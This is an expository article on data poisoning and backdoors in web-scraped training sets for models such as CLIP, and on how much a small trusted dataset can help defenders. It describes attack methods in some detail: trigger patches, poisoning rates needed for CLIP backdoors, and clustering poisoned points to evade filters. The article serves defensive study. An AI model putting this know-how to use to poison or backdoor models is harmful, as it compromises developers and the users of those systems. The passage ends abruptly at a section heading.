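# Trusted data in training on web-scraped datasets: why defenders assume it, what justifies it and how far it can repair a model

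## Poisoned web data and the defender's problem

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker changes some training examples or plants new ones, and the developer unknowingly trains on them. Developers who collect their data from the open web are exposed because almost anyone can publish there and nobody can read it all. Zeng, Pan and colleagues pointed out in *META-SIFT* (2022) that most defences assume the developer also holds a trusted set, a much smaller collection whose examples the developer takes to be clean and correctly labelled. The large collection, which nobody has fully checked, is the untrusted data. To use such a defence, the developer has to find a trusted set and know how far a few hundred or a few thousand good examples can counteract bad ones hidden among millions.

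### From web page to training set

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images paired with the text that appeared with them on the web. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives N × N combinations, of which N are real pairs. It then adjusts two networks, one for images and one for text, so that real pairs get similar vectors and the other combinations get dissimilar ones. The text replaces the labels used to train an ordinary classifier. After training, a user can classify photographs without training the model further, by checking whether each picture's vector is closer to that of "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification.

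Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built a training set of 400 million image-text pairs by searching public web sources for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, taking up to 20,000 pairs per query. ImageNet, the hand-labelled collection that was then standard in computer vision, has 1.28 million training images. Labelling it cost an estimated several million dollars, according to Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*.

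OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most replications of CLIP rely on open collections instead, above all those of the LAION group. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues built the largest of these, described in *LAION-5B* (2022), from Common Crawl, a public archive whose recent snapshots each cover around 3 billion web pages. From the page code they took every image address that came with an alt-text, the description that a screen reader reads aloud. About 300 small rented machines downloaded the images, 10,000 links at a time. Software then removed texts of fewer than five characters, images of less than 5 kilobytes and some redundant or potentially malicious files. Finally, an existing CLIP model scored how well each text matched its picture, and the team dropped English pairs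 with a similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26. This last filter removed around 90% of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion.

LAION publishes its datasets as lists of image addresses and texts, without the pictures. A developer who wants to train on one downloads the images, possibly years later, from whoever owns the addresses by then. Other collections, such as Wikipedia's, come as periodic snapshots of the content itself. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could exploit either arrangement.

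No one looks at every example during this process because there are too many. At five seconds per image-caption pair, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to check CLIP's 400 million pairs and about 4,000 years to check LAION-5B. A large laboratory could pay for the CLIP review, but five seconds is enough to check little more than whether a caption fits its picture.

Automatic filters do not catch all harmful data. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that harmful images were likely to pass their own filters, and they advised against using the data in deployed systems without careful investigation. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that the released dataset was later found to contain an estimated 700 million duplicate images, and links to suspected child sexual abuse material, which led LAION to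 issue a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs. Deliberate attacks can evade such filters even more easily. Carlini and Terzis point out that the cleaning software was designed to remove obvious noise, not to provide security. Adding slight random noise to an image, or a few irrelevant words to its caption, defeats a check for exact duplicates.

### Mistakes, junk and poison

A bad training example can be an honest mistake. An annotator might pick the wrong class, or a search engine might return the wrong picture for a query that the scraper then records as the label. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) defines an example with recorded label ỹ as mislabelled when ỹ ≠ f(x), where f(x) is the true label of the input x. Many inputs have no single true label, such as a photograph that shows both a dog and a sofa.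 For these, the paper counts a label as wrong if its true probability, given the input, falls below a chosen threshold τ.

Other examples contain no errors but have poor descriptions of their images. Radford and colleagues found that many pictures in a collection of 100 million Flickr photographs had titles like "20160716_113957.JPG", or descriptions that gave only the camera's exposure settings. They kept only the images with natural-language titles or descriptions in English, which left 15 million. LAION-5B has similar captions, such as product tags and keywords meant for search engines.

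Poisoning differs from both in that somebody has chosen the errors. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues note that neural networks withstand large amounts of random label noise, but a minuscule amount of adversarial noise is enough to plant a specific mistake. Suppose 10,000 of a million dog photographs have random wrong captions, such as "cat", "truck" or "sofa". Nothing in the pictures predicts which wrong caption they have, so training largely averages the errors away. The problem would be far worse with only 100 wrong captions if all of them were "cat" and all 100 pictures contained the same yellow square, because the square would then predict "cat" perfectly within this data.

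This is also why defenders cannot simply borrow methods for cleaning up label noise. Researchers often model such noise as a table of probabilities, in which each entry is the chance that an example of class j gets the label i. Such a table cannot represent an adversary who picks individual examples and marks them. George and colleagues make no assumption about the structure of the noise, but they still exclude poisoning from their survey.

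### What the attacker changes

Zeng and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by which part of an example the attacker alters. A label-only attack gives an unaltered image a wrong label. A feature-only attack, which most researchers call clean-label poisoning, alters the image but leaves the label correct. The classic backdoor attack changes both the image and the label.

*CleanCLIP* (2023) tests the two main variants by poisoning 1,500 images from a collection of 3 million captioned web pictures. In most of their attacks, the experimenters chose images at random, added a small pattern to each, and replaced its caption with one for the class they wanted the model to output. In the clean-label version, they added the pattern only to images whose real caption contained the word "banana" and left the caption unchanged. These examples are poisoned even though their labels are correct, so a trusted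 set needs to be free of planted patterns as well as correctly labeled, and checking the labels confirms only that they are correct. The filter that LAION used would probably not help either, because it scores how well the text fits the picture, and here the fit is good.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the clean-label attacker, who cannot control the labels, more realistic than one who can, though this attacker typically needs more poisoned examples. In malware detection, for instance, anybody can submit a file to a platform that collects threats, but antivirus software assigns the label. Yet *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only against attacks that change labels.

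Attackers also have different goals. Some try to make the whole model worse, which NIST considers usually detectable because the ordinary performance figures drop. Targeted poisoning aims to make the model err on one input or a handful, such as a single photograph. A backdoor is more flexible because the model gives the attacker's chosen output on any input that contains a pattern the attacker has picked, called the trigger.

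### A stop sign with a yellow square

The best-known example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They worked with 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They made copies of stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, labelled the copies as speed limits, and trained a detector on the originals and the copies together. The detector's average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for one trained without the copies. When the square was present, it took 90.3% of stop signs for speed limits. The three then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector reported a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

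In that scenario the attacker trains the model and hands it to a customer. When a developer scrapes the web, the developer trains the model and the attacker can only contribute data. Carlini and Terzis showed in 2021 that contributing data is enough to plant a backdoor. They added a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard patch to 300 of the 3 million images (0.01%) in the collection that *CleanCLIP* later used, and paired those images with captions for a class of their choice. In zero-shot classification, a CLIP-style model trained on this data assigned patched images to that class about half the time. Three poisoned pairs were enough for a 40% chance of making a model misclassify one particular image. Later work, such as *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), still gives 0.01% as a poisoning rate at which backdoors in CLIP often succeed.

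The poisoning rate needed for a backdoor is easy to mix up with the rate needed to make a model misread a single chosen image. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) write that 400 poisoned pairs among CLIP's 400 million are enough for a backdoor. That is 0.0001%, the rate Carlini and Terzis report for misreading a single image. Their backdoor rate is 0.01%, so an attacker would need 40,000 pairs. Even that figure assumes the rate holds for a dataset of CLIP's size, and Carlini and Terzis tested on no more than 15 million images.

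### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two measurements describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. Zeng and colleagues calculate attack success rate only on inputs from classes other than the target, because correct classifications of target-class images would otherwise count as successful attacks.

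Suppose a test set has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 from each of ten classes, and the attacker's target class is "cat". The model labels 9,500 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%. If the attacker adds the trigger to the 9,000 photographs that do not show cats, the model labels 8,910 of them "cat", so the attack success rate is 99%. Both rates can be high because they are measured on different inputs. The developer, who does not know the trigger, can compute only the clean accuracy. Even if ten triggered photographs were in the test set and the model got all ten wrong, accuracy would fall only from 95% to 94.9%, which is well within the chance variation for a test of this size.

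A defender needs both the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean inputs to judge a repair. Lukas and Kerschbaum observe that resetting a model's weights always removes a backdoor but leaves the model useless. With ten classes, the reset model would perform at chance, scoring about 10% on both measures. *BackdoorBench* (2024) adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model labels correctly. If a repaired detector reads a triggered stop sign as a warning sign instead of a speed limit, the attack success rate falls but the driver is no better off.

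### Where a defender can act

A developer who controls every stage from data collection to deployment has several opportunities to stop poisoned examples from doing harm, and a trusted set can help with nearly all of them.

| Stage | What the defender does | What the trusted set is for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Decides which sites, archives or contributors to collect from | Nothing yet; reliable sources are where the set may come from |
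| Filtering examples | Removes suspicious examples before training | Shows a detector what unaltered examples look like |
| Robust training | Changes the training so that bad examples count for less | Measures which examples help and which do damage |
| Inspecting the model | Looks for a backdoor in the trained model | Supplies clean inputs on which to try possible triggers |
| Repairing the model | Changes the weights to remove the backdoor | Supplies the examples for further training, and a check on accuracy |
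| Guarding it in use | Screens or alters inputs as they arrive | Gives a baseline against which an input looks odd |

NIST finds that filtering works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data than when the poisoning is stealthy. An attack that needs only one example in ten thousand is therefore hard to filter out. During training, one approach to wrong labels is to search for the examples whose removal most improves accuracy on a clean validation set. This approach requires the defender to have a clean set to measure the improvement.

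Defenders often inspect a model by searching for the trigger. For each class, they look for a pattern that pushes clean images into that class when pasted onto them, then check the patterns for anything suspicious. To repair the model, they can paste such a pattern onto trusted images, keep the correct labels, and train the model a little further so that it unlearns the link between pattern and class. Another method, fine-pruning, runs clean images through the network and removes the neurons that barely respond. There is some reason to expect this to work, since Gu and colleagues had found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign detector that were active only when the trigger was present.

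Most of the research concerns this late stage. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of defences act after training and 33% during it, while less than 5% act before training or combine stages. They regret this because a defender who waits for the finished model faces an attack that has already succeeded. They also found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, small collections of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and their own experiments showed that success on these does not carry over to harder datasets. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* notes that CLIP raises a further difficulty, because many older methods need class labels and its training images come with web captions instead.

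The trusted sets in these experiments are small. When Zeng and colleagues tested five representative defences, they gave 100 images each to a filter and a robust-training method, and 1,000 each to an inspection method and two repair methods. Abad and colleagues describe access to clean examples outside the training data as a standard assumption in the field. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues had found the same assumption nearly everywhere, with hardly any discussion of whether it was valid.

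## What defenders assume about trusted data, and why

A paper on a defence normally includes a threat model, which describes what the attacker and the defender each know and can do. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's threat model, the defender controls the whole process, from collecting data to deploying the model. The defender has a vast training set that an attacker may have manipulated, and a small set of trustworthy examples with ground-truth labels. This smaller set is "insufficient to train an accurate model from scratch". Lukas and Kerschbaum call it realistic to assume that the defender has trustworthy data, because some web sources are more trustworthy than others, such as those that restrict who can post.

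They also write the assumption as a game, which is stricter than the sentence. The defender collects n clean images at random from some distribution, along with m poisoned images from the attacker, and trains a model on whatever remains after filtering. The defender then receives r trusted images with correct labels and uses them to repair the model. The score is the expected clean accuracy minus the expected attack success rate. A backdoored model with 95% accuracy and a 99% attack success rate scores −0.04. A repair that removed the backdoor completely but lowered accuracy by two points would raise the score to 0.93.

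In the game, the r trusted images come from the same distribution as the clean training images and the test images. A source that restricts who can post does not supply such images. A moderated site for bird photographers, for example, has sharp pictures taken with long lenses, while a model trained on the open web also has to recognise blurred birds, drawings of birds and things that are not birds. Even if the restrictions kept out every attacker, the defender would have a clean set but not the random sample that the game requires.

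### Five claims in one assumption

Defenders who assume trusted data assume five things about it: it exists, it is clean, its labels are correct, it covers the inputs that matter, and it is small. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. For example, a developer building a traffic-sign classifier from web photographs might have a small, clean, correctly labeled set that lacks some of the signs the classifier must recognize.

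A developer who trains on scraped data may have no trusted set at all. Zeng and colleagues point out that many developers now train only on data from untrusted sources, such as web scrapes or vendors. Such data contains plenty of clean examples. If 100 of a million scraped images are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no poison about 90% of the time. But if 1% of the images are poisoned, that chance falls below 0.01%. Because the developer does not know the poisoning rate, even a clean sample is of little use, since they have no reason to believe it is clean.

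A set can also contain poison when every label is correct. Suppose the developer takes 1,000 photographs from an archive whose volunteers check every label. If an attacker uploaded 20 of them, all stop signs with the same faint pattern and all labelled as stop signs, those photographs would pass the check. Zeng and colleagues found that some defences fail with less contamination than that.

Wrong labels on unaltered pictures cause a different problem. If the developer photographs the signs from its own cars and a contractor labels them, no outsider has altered the images, but the contractor may confuse warning signs with speed limit signs. A repair method that trains the model further on these examples would teach it the contractor's mistakes.

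Coverage fails if, for instance, the developer took all 1,000 pictures in daylight and the classifier also has to work at night. Recent experiments with *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) show how much this can matter. *SCR* filters training images by comparing each one with trusted images of the same class. It first trains a classifier on the untrusted data and extracts the classifier's internal features for every image. For each untrusted image, it finds the weighted average of the trusted features that is closest to the image's own features, and subtracts it. The remainder, called the residual, is the part that the trusted images don't account for. Images that contain the same planted pattern should have residuals that point in a similar direction.

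An unusual clean image also leaves a large residual if no mixture of trusted images resembles it. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of trusted images per class from 3 to 50, the smallest sets gave poor detection. They attribute this partly to small sets missing some of the variation within each class, and partly to the difficulty of setting a reliable threshold from so few images. The share of poisoned images caught largely levelled off at around 30 trusted images per class. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a different filter and found that the spread of verified clean examples across classes mattered more than their number.

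Some threat models explicitly require coverage. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) assumes a small reference set from the same distribution as the model's training data. Abad and colleagues regard this as more realistic than assuming access to clean training data, which someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually does not have. The condition is still hard to meet for a model like CLIP, because nobody outside OpenAI can draw a random sample from its unreleased training pairs or confirm that another collection resembles them.

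Finally, the trusted set has to be small, or the defence has no purpose. A hospital with 500,000 scans whose diagnoses specialists have confirmed may satisfy every other part of the assumption, but it can probably train on those scans without any web data.

### How much trusted data defences assume

The size of a "small" trusted set varies widely. Han and colleagues list either 100 or 1,000 images for the five defences that Zeng and colleagues tested. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) assumes 250 clean examples for BaDLoss, a filter for datasets that several attacks have poisoned at once. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives 10 examples per class as a typical amount. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) instead allows the defender no additional samples, and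 *SpecGuard* (2026), a defence for language models, relies mainly on a trusted model.

| Defence | What it does | Trusted data assumed | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy shortcuts | Trains robustly | None | *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* |
| Frequency detector | Filters examples | 100 images | Zeng and colleagues; Han and colleagues |
| MW-Net | Trains robustly | 100 images | Zeng and colleagues; Han and colleagues |
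| Prototype-guided learning | Trains robustly | For example, 10 images per class | *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* |
| BaDLoss | Filters examples | 250 images | Alex and colleagues |
| SCR | Filters examples | 30 images per class | Yang and colleagues |
| MNTD | Inspects the model | 1,000 images | Zeng and colleagues; Han and colleagues |
| Neural Cleanse | Inspects and repairs the model | 1,000 images | Zeng and colleagues; Han and colleagues |
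| I-BAU | Repairs the model | 1,000 images | Zeng and colleagues; Han and colleagues |
| Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair | Repairs the model | 1% of CIFAR-10 or 2.5% of ImageNet | Lukas and Kerschbaum |
| De-Pois | Filters examples | 20% of the training data | Han and colleagues |
| SpecGuard | Guards a language model in use | A little harmless traffic and a clean small model | *SpecGuard* |

The units make these figures look more alike than they are. Thirty images per class is 300 images on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 3,000 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). One per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 500, while 2.5% of ImageNet is about 32,000. If a model on the scale of CLIP needed 2.5%, its developer would have to find 10 million trusted image-text pairs. At five seconds per pair, checking them would take one person about seven years of full-time work.

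Verifying an example would take more than five seconds. Han and colleagues argue that poison with correct labels looks like ordinary data, so each example requires careful scrutiny, and the total work grows in proportion to the number of examples. If an expert needs ten minutes per example, 250 examples take about a week of full-time work, 1,000 take a month, and the 10,000 that De-Pois uses on CIFAR-10 take most of a year. A company that spends millions on training can afford a month of expert time, though perhaps a university group cannot.

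Defenders give different reasons for believing they could obtain such a set. Lukas and Kerschbaum point to sources that restrict posting. Alex and colleagues say that trusted people could create the examples or pick them out by hand, and they cite nine other defences that also assume clean examples. Others mostly follow precedent. Yang and colleagues adopt the assumption in their threat model as a common setting in earlier work, and *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* likewise follows a previous paper. In 2022 Zeng and colleagues complained that hardly anyone had examined the assumption, and their complaint largely applies to these newer papers too. Following precedent makes it easier to compare two defences on equal terms, but it is not evidence that a developer can find the data.

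*SpecGuard* has a more concrete justification, though it is also incomplete. The method applies to services that speed up a large language model by having a small "draft" model propose the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. If the large model has a backdoor that the draft model lacks, an unusual rejection rate can reveal it. The operator can use a small public model as the draft and verify its hash, a short code computed from the file. A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since publication, but not that the draft model's training data were clean, so the operator still has to trust whoever trained it. The paper considers a poisoned draft model as a separate case.

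### Between too little and enough

Collecting more trusted data would help with many of these problems. But Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, observe that a defender with a large amount of it can train on it alone, and so needs no defence against poisoning. A defender with very little may fail to stop the attack, or may stop it only by rejecting good examples that don't resemble the trusted ones. The assumption therefore matters only when a defender has enough trusted data for a defence to work but too little to train on alone.

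Where this range lies depends on the task and the method. According to Han and colleagues, the accuracy and F1 score of De-Pois both fall from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as its trusted set shrinks from 20% of the training data to 0.5%. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned examples that De-Pois catches with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. A trusted set of 20% is near the upper end of the range. A developer who has verified 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images should at least measure how well a model trained on those 10,000 performs before adding any of the others.

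The upper limit on trusted data changes when a defender starts from a pretrained model. Adapting a model like CLIP to a particular task may take only a few thousand trusted examples, far fewer than training from scratch. But the pretrained model was trained on web data and may already contain a backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum's phrase "from scratch" matters because a trusted set large enough to adapt a model may be too small to replace the untrusted data the model was trained on.

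Koh and colleagues describe Reject on Negative Impact, an early filter from 2008 that can reject good data. It trains one model on the trusted set alone and another on the trusted set plus a single candidate example, and rejects the candidate if the two models differ significantly. A poisoned example may well cause such a difference, but so may a correctly labelled photograph of a sign at night if the trusted set has none. The smaller the trusted set, the more often good examples will be unlike anything in it, and such examples are the reason for using web data.

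In 2018 Koh and colleagues considered it an open question whether a small trusted set could defeat attackers without this loss. Yang and colleagues got encouraging results with a filter that used 30 trusted images per class. It caught at least 98% of the poisoned images in every attack they tested, and on average it wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean ones. After they removed the flagged images and retrained, the average attack success rate was below 1%, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a model trained on the original clean data.

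Two details make the result less general. The filter removes images only from classes it finds suspicious, so its mistakes are concentrated in those classes. If it singles out one class of CIFAR-10, wrongly flagging 2% of all clean images means losing nearly a fifth of that class. The filter also depends on the attacker having a single target class, which stands out from the rest. When Yang and colleagues switched off the step that picks suspicious classes, the filter wrongly flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images. They attribute this to the filter fitting the suspicious direction to the untrusted images themselves and so picking up accidental patterns in them. Thirty trusted images per class could not correct for this, and the method worked because it also assumed a single target class.

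### Why something has to be trusted

In general, no algorithm can work out which examples are bad from the untrusted data alone. Suppose two archives each contain 10,000 skin photographs, including many of a certain kind of mole. The mole is always labeled harmless in the first archive and cancerous in the second. The labels within each archive are consistent, so checking for contradictions would not reveal which archive is wrong.

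Perhaps the first archive is right and an attacker fabricated the second, or the other way round. The files are identical in both cases, so an algorithm that reads only the files must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Doubling the number of photographs from each archive would only repeat the contradiction. A single biopsy would help a great deal, because its result comes from outside the two archives and the developer has independent reason to believe it.

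If one archive were three times as large as the other, choosing the larger one would still require the developer to trust that most of the data come from honest contributors. Where anyone can upload, an attacker may be able to produce the larger archive.

Poison usually makes up far less than half of a web scrape, but the clean majority isn't always a safe guide because it may include no examples of the inputs the attacker cares about. For example, if a dataset of a million pictures includes 100 with a yellow square, and an attacker made all 100, poison is 0.01% of the dataset but 100% of the pictures with the square.

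Attackers can also exploit defences that use untrusted data to learn what normal examples look like. One common filter throws out any example that is far from its nearest neighbours. Koh and colleagues evaded it by placing their poisoned points in tight clusters. The version they tested used the five nearest neighbours, so in a cluster of six almost identical poisoned points, each point has five close neighbours. In experiments published in 2018, with linear classifiers and 3% poisoned data, their attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%, despite a range of such defences. They also mention a later filter that measures distance only to trusted points. This removes the advantage of clustering, because poisoned points no longer count as one another's neighbours.

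Newer detectors of this kind are still unreliable. In the 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, FLARE, a detector that uses no clean examples, caught between 33% and 53% of poisoned images on average, depending on the dataset. Two detectors that use trusted examples, SCAn and Beatrix, also did poorly on one of the three datasets, where each caught 40% or less.

A defence without trusted data has to assume something about what poisoned examples look like. Some defences assume that a model learns them faster than clean ones, but Alex and colleagues found in 2024 that it learns them faster under some attacks and slower under others. Their defence, BaDLoss, therefore adds 250 trusted clean images to the training set and records how the model's error on every image changes during training. It compares each image with the 50 clean images whose error changed most similarly, and rejects the 40%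 of images that are furthest from their clean neighbours. This comparison lets it detect images that the model learns either faster or slower than normal. It also discards many clean images, since only about 8% of the images in the CIFAR-10 experiment were poisoned.

### List-decodable and semi-verified learning

The two archives left the developer with only two possibilities, which is already a lot of progress. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) turned this observation into a theory. They suppose that a fraction α of n data points come from p*, the distribution the learner wants to know about. They assume nothing about the rest, which an attacker may have chosen after seeing the good points.

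Suppose that half the data is drawn from p* (α = ½) and the goal is to estimate the mean of p*. The bad half might look exactly like the good half, except shifted far to one side. No algorithm can tell which half is real, but an algorithm could report both means. A problem is (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be within error ε. Balcan and others introduced this idea in 2008 for clustering.

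The semi-verified model adds the trusted set. The learner again sees n points, of which an unknown subset of αn comes from p* and the rest are arbitrary, but it also sees k points verified to come from p*. The verified points are therefore clean and correct, and because they are drawn at random from p*, they also have the coverage that Lukas and Kerschbaum's game requires. A fraction α of the untrusted points must still be genuine, because otherwise they might all be noise, and the learner would have only the k verified points to work with.

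A short list is possible because bad points that resemble the good ones can shift the answer only slightly, while very different ones form their own groups, and the algorithm can list a separate answer for each group. To keep the right answer off the list, an attacker would have to hide the structure of the good data completely.

Suppose a fraction α of n points in d dimensions are good, the good points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and n is at least d/α. To estimate the mean, the algorithm outputs at most a constant multiple of 1/α candidates. At least one candidate lies within a constant multiple of σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as αn grows. The square-root factor is about 1.7 when half the data are good, 5.5 when a tenth are good and 23 when a hundredth are good. If at least 51% of the data are good,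 a single candidate is enough.

A learner with a list of m candidates can use verified points to choose among them. Charikar and colleagues expect this to take a number of points proportional to log m, so the trusted set can be much smaller than if the learner had to learn from it alone. Conversely, if a problem can be solved with k verified points, a learner with none can pick k points at random from the untrusted data and treat them as verified. All k will be good with probability about α^k, so repeating this about (1/α)^k times will probably produce at least one good answer. With α = 0.1 and k = 2, the list would contain roughly 100 answers.

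Beyond estimating means, the theory requires each data point to have a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function. The algorithm then narrows the possible parameters down to an ellipsoid containing at least one parameter whose average loss on p* exceeds the best possible by no more than a constant multiple of S·r/√α. Here r is the radius of the original parameter space, and S measures how much the gradients of the good points' losses vary in the direction where they vary most. A single verified point is then enough to choose a good parameter from the ellipsoid with high probability, if the loss depends on the data point only through a weighted sum of its features and changes no faster than that sum does.

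To get a short list of individual answers instead of a region, the losses must also be strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at or above some minimum rate everywhere. Mean estimation meets this condition.

None of this gives a developer a guarantee for an image classifier, because neural networks do not have convex losses. Charikar and colleagues show that their general bound is almost uninformative even for a simple linear classifier. It permits an excess loss of a constant multiple of 1/√α, while an untrained classifier with all its weights at zero has a loss of only log 2, or about 0.69. Their results are also designed for datasets that are mostly bad, and the error bound does not shrink to zero as α approaches 1. A web scrape with 0.01% poison has an α of 0.9999. The theory does explain why a small trusted set could be more useful than its size suggests, since choosing between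 a few answers takes much less information than finding them.

### How many examples it takes to choose

The number of trusted examples the defender needs depends on how often the candidates disagree. Suppose two labelling rules give different labels on a fraction p of inputs, and one of the two is correct. The rules agree on a random trusted example with probability 1 − p, so n random examples all fail to show which rule is correct with probability (1 − p)^n. To reduce this to 1% or less, the defender needs n ≥ ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p).

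If the rules disagree on 10% of inputs, 44 trusted examples give a 99% chance that at least one falls where they disagree, and its correct label shows which rule is wrong. If the rules disagree on only 0.1% of inputs, the same chance requires 4,603 examples. At 0.01%, it requires about 46,000.

The calculation can also start from the sizes that defences assume. With 99% probability, 100 random trusted examples will expose a disagreement that affects 4.5% of inputs or more. This limit falls to 1.8% for 250 examples, about 0.46% for 1,000, and about 0.05% for the 10,000 images that De-Pois uses. A disagreement half as common as the limit goes unnoticed about 10% of the time, and one a tenth as common about 63% of the time.

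The number of examples needed to identify the correct rule grows slowly with the number of candidates. Suppose one of ten rules is correct and each of the others is wrong on at least 10% of inputs. Then 65 examples are enough to expose all nine wrong rules with 99% probability. For 1,000 rules, the number is 110. This slow growth is the log m in Charikar and colleagues' argument. Making the wrong rules' errors rarer increases the number much more than adding candidates does. If the errors are a hundred times rarer, exposing the wrong rules takes about a hundred times as many examples.

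These numbers depend on the other parts of the assumption. If some trusted labels are wrong, one deciding example may point to the wrong rule, so the defender needs several that agree. If the rules differ only on signs photographed at night and every trusted picture was taken by day, p is zero within the trusted set, though it may be higher on the road.

An attacker who plants a backdoor creates the same difficulty on purpose. Apart from chance differences between training runs, the traffic-sign detector that read stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits differs from a clean detector only on signs that carry the square. A trusted set free of triggers contains no such signs, so even a million more examples from the same source would not reveal the difference. The defender has to create examples that could reveal it, for instance by pasting possible triggers onto trusted images whose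 correct labels are known.

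## Whether restricting who may post makes a source trustworthy

Lukas and Kerschbaum justify the trusted set with a single example: some sources are more trustworthy "by restricting who can post content to these platforms". The remark takes up half a sentence of their threat model, and they name no platform. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Few people can post on the source.
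2. Those people are honest.
3. They are competent, so what they post is accurate.
4. Their content carries correct labels for the task the developer has in mind.
5. Nobody changes the content between posting and scraping.

If all five premises hold, everything the developer scrapes from the source is clean and correctly labelled. A posting restriction guarantees only that few people can post. The other four premises need separate support, and an attacker has to make only one premise false.

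In Lukas and Kerschbaum's game, the defender repairs the model with images that are certainly clean, and a source can be much better than the open web without meeting that standard. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, advised developers in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) to protect data cryptographically on its way from a trusted source. But they added that a developer still cannot be sure the data were correct, or that nobody had attacked them, before they left the source.

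### What the restrictions check

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but administrators can protect a page at one of several levels described in Wikipedia's protection policy. Semi-protection shuts out unregistered users and accounts that Wikipedia has not yet confirmed. Extended confirmed protection admits only accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made more than 500 edits. Under pending changes protection, new users can still edit, but most readers do not see their edits until a reviewer or administrator approves them. Of these three levels, only pending changes protection requires someone to look at the edit itself.

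arXiv is a server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Anyone submitting to a subject area for the first time needs an endorsement, usually from an established author in the field. The endorser should know the applicant or look at the paper, but does not have to verify that the work is correct. A volunteer then makes what arXiv's page on its *Volunteer Moderators* calls quick checks of subject and scholarly character. If a paper looks acceptable, "the moderator does nothing and the submission gets posted". SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, states in its *Moderation Policy* that it does no peer review and does not evaluate papers thoroughly.

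Reputation points on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, do little to limit who writes answers. Users earn the points mostly when others vote up their posts, and the points mainly unlock powers such as editing other people's posts without review. A new user can answer most questions straight away. A model developer could still use the scores to choose answers. Verification on social media also does little to limit who posts, since people without a badge can usually post too. A badge that anyone can buy is evidence of little more than a payment, while one that requires an identity document at least connects the account to a person.

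Peer-reviewed journals check the most. Editors send a paper to specialists, who read all of it and can recommend rejection because it is wrong.

| Restriction | What someone needs in order to post | What the platform checks |
|---|---|---|
| Extended confirmed protection (Wikipedia) | An account 30 days old with more than 500 edits | Past conduct |
| Pending changes protection (Wikipedia) | For new users, a reviewer's approval | Content, one edit at a time |
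| Endorsement (arXiv) | Usually the support of an established author | Standing in the field |
| Moderation (arXiv) | No objection from a volunteer | Content, briefly |
| Reputation (Stack Overflow) | Nothing for most answers | Past conduct, through other users' votes |
| Paid badge (social media) | Nothing; the badge costs money | Payment |
| Identity badge (social media) | Nothing; the badge requires a document | Identity |
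| Peer review (journals) | Approval from editors and reviewers | Content, in depth |

Platforms designed these checks to keep out vandalism, spam and bad scholarship. None of them involves looking for a faint pattern in an image's pixels or judging whether a caption is suitable for training a classifier.

### How arXiv tightened its rules

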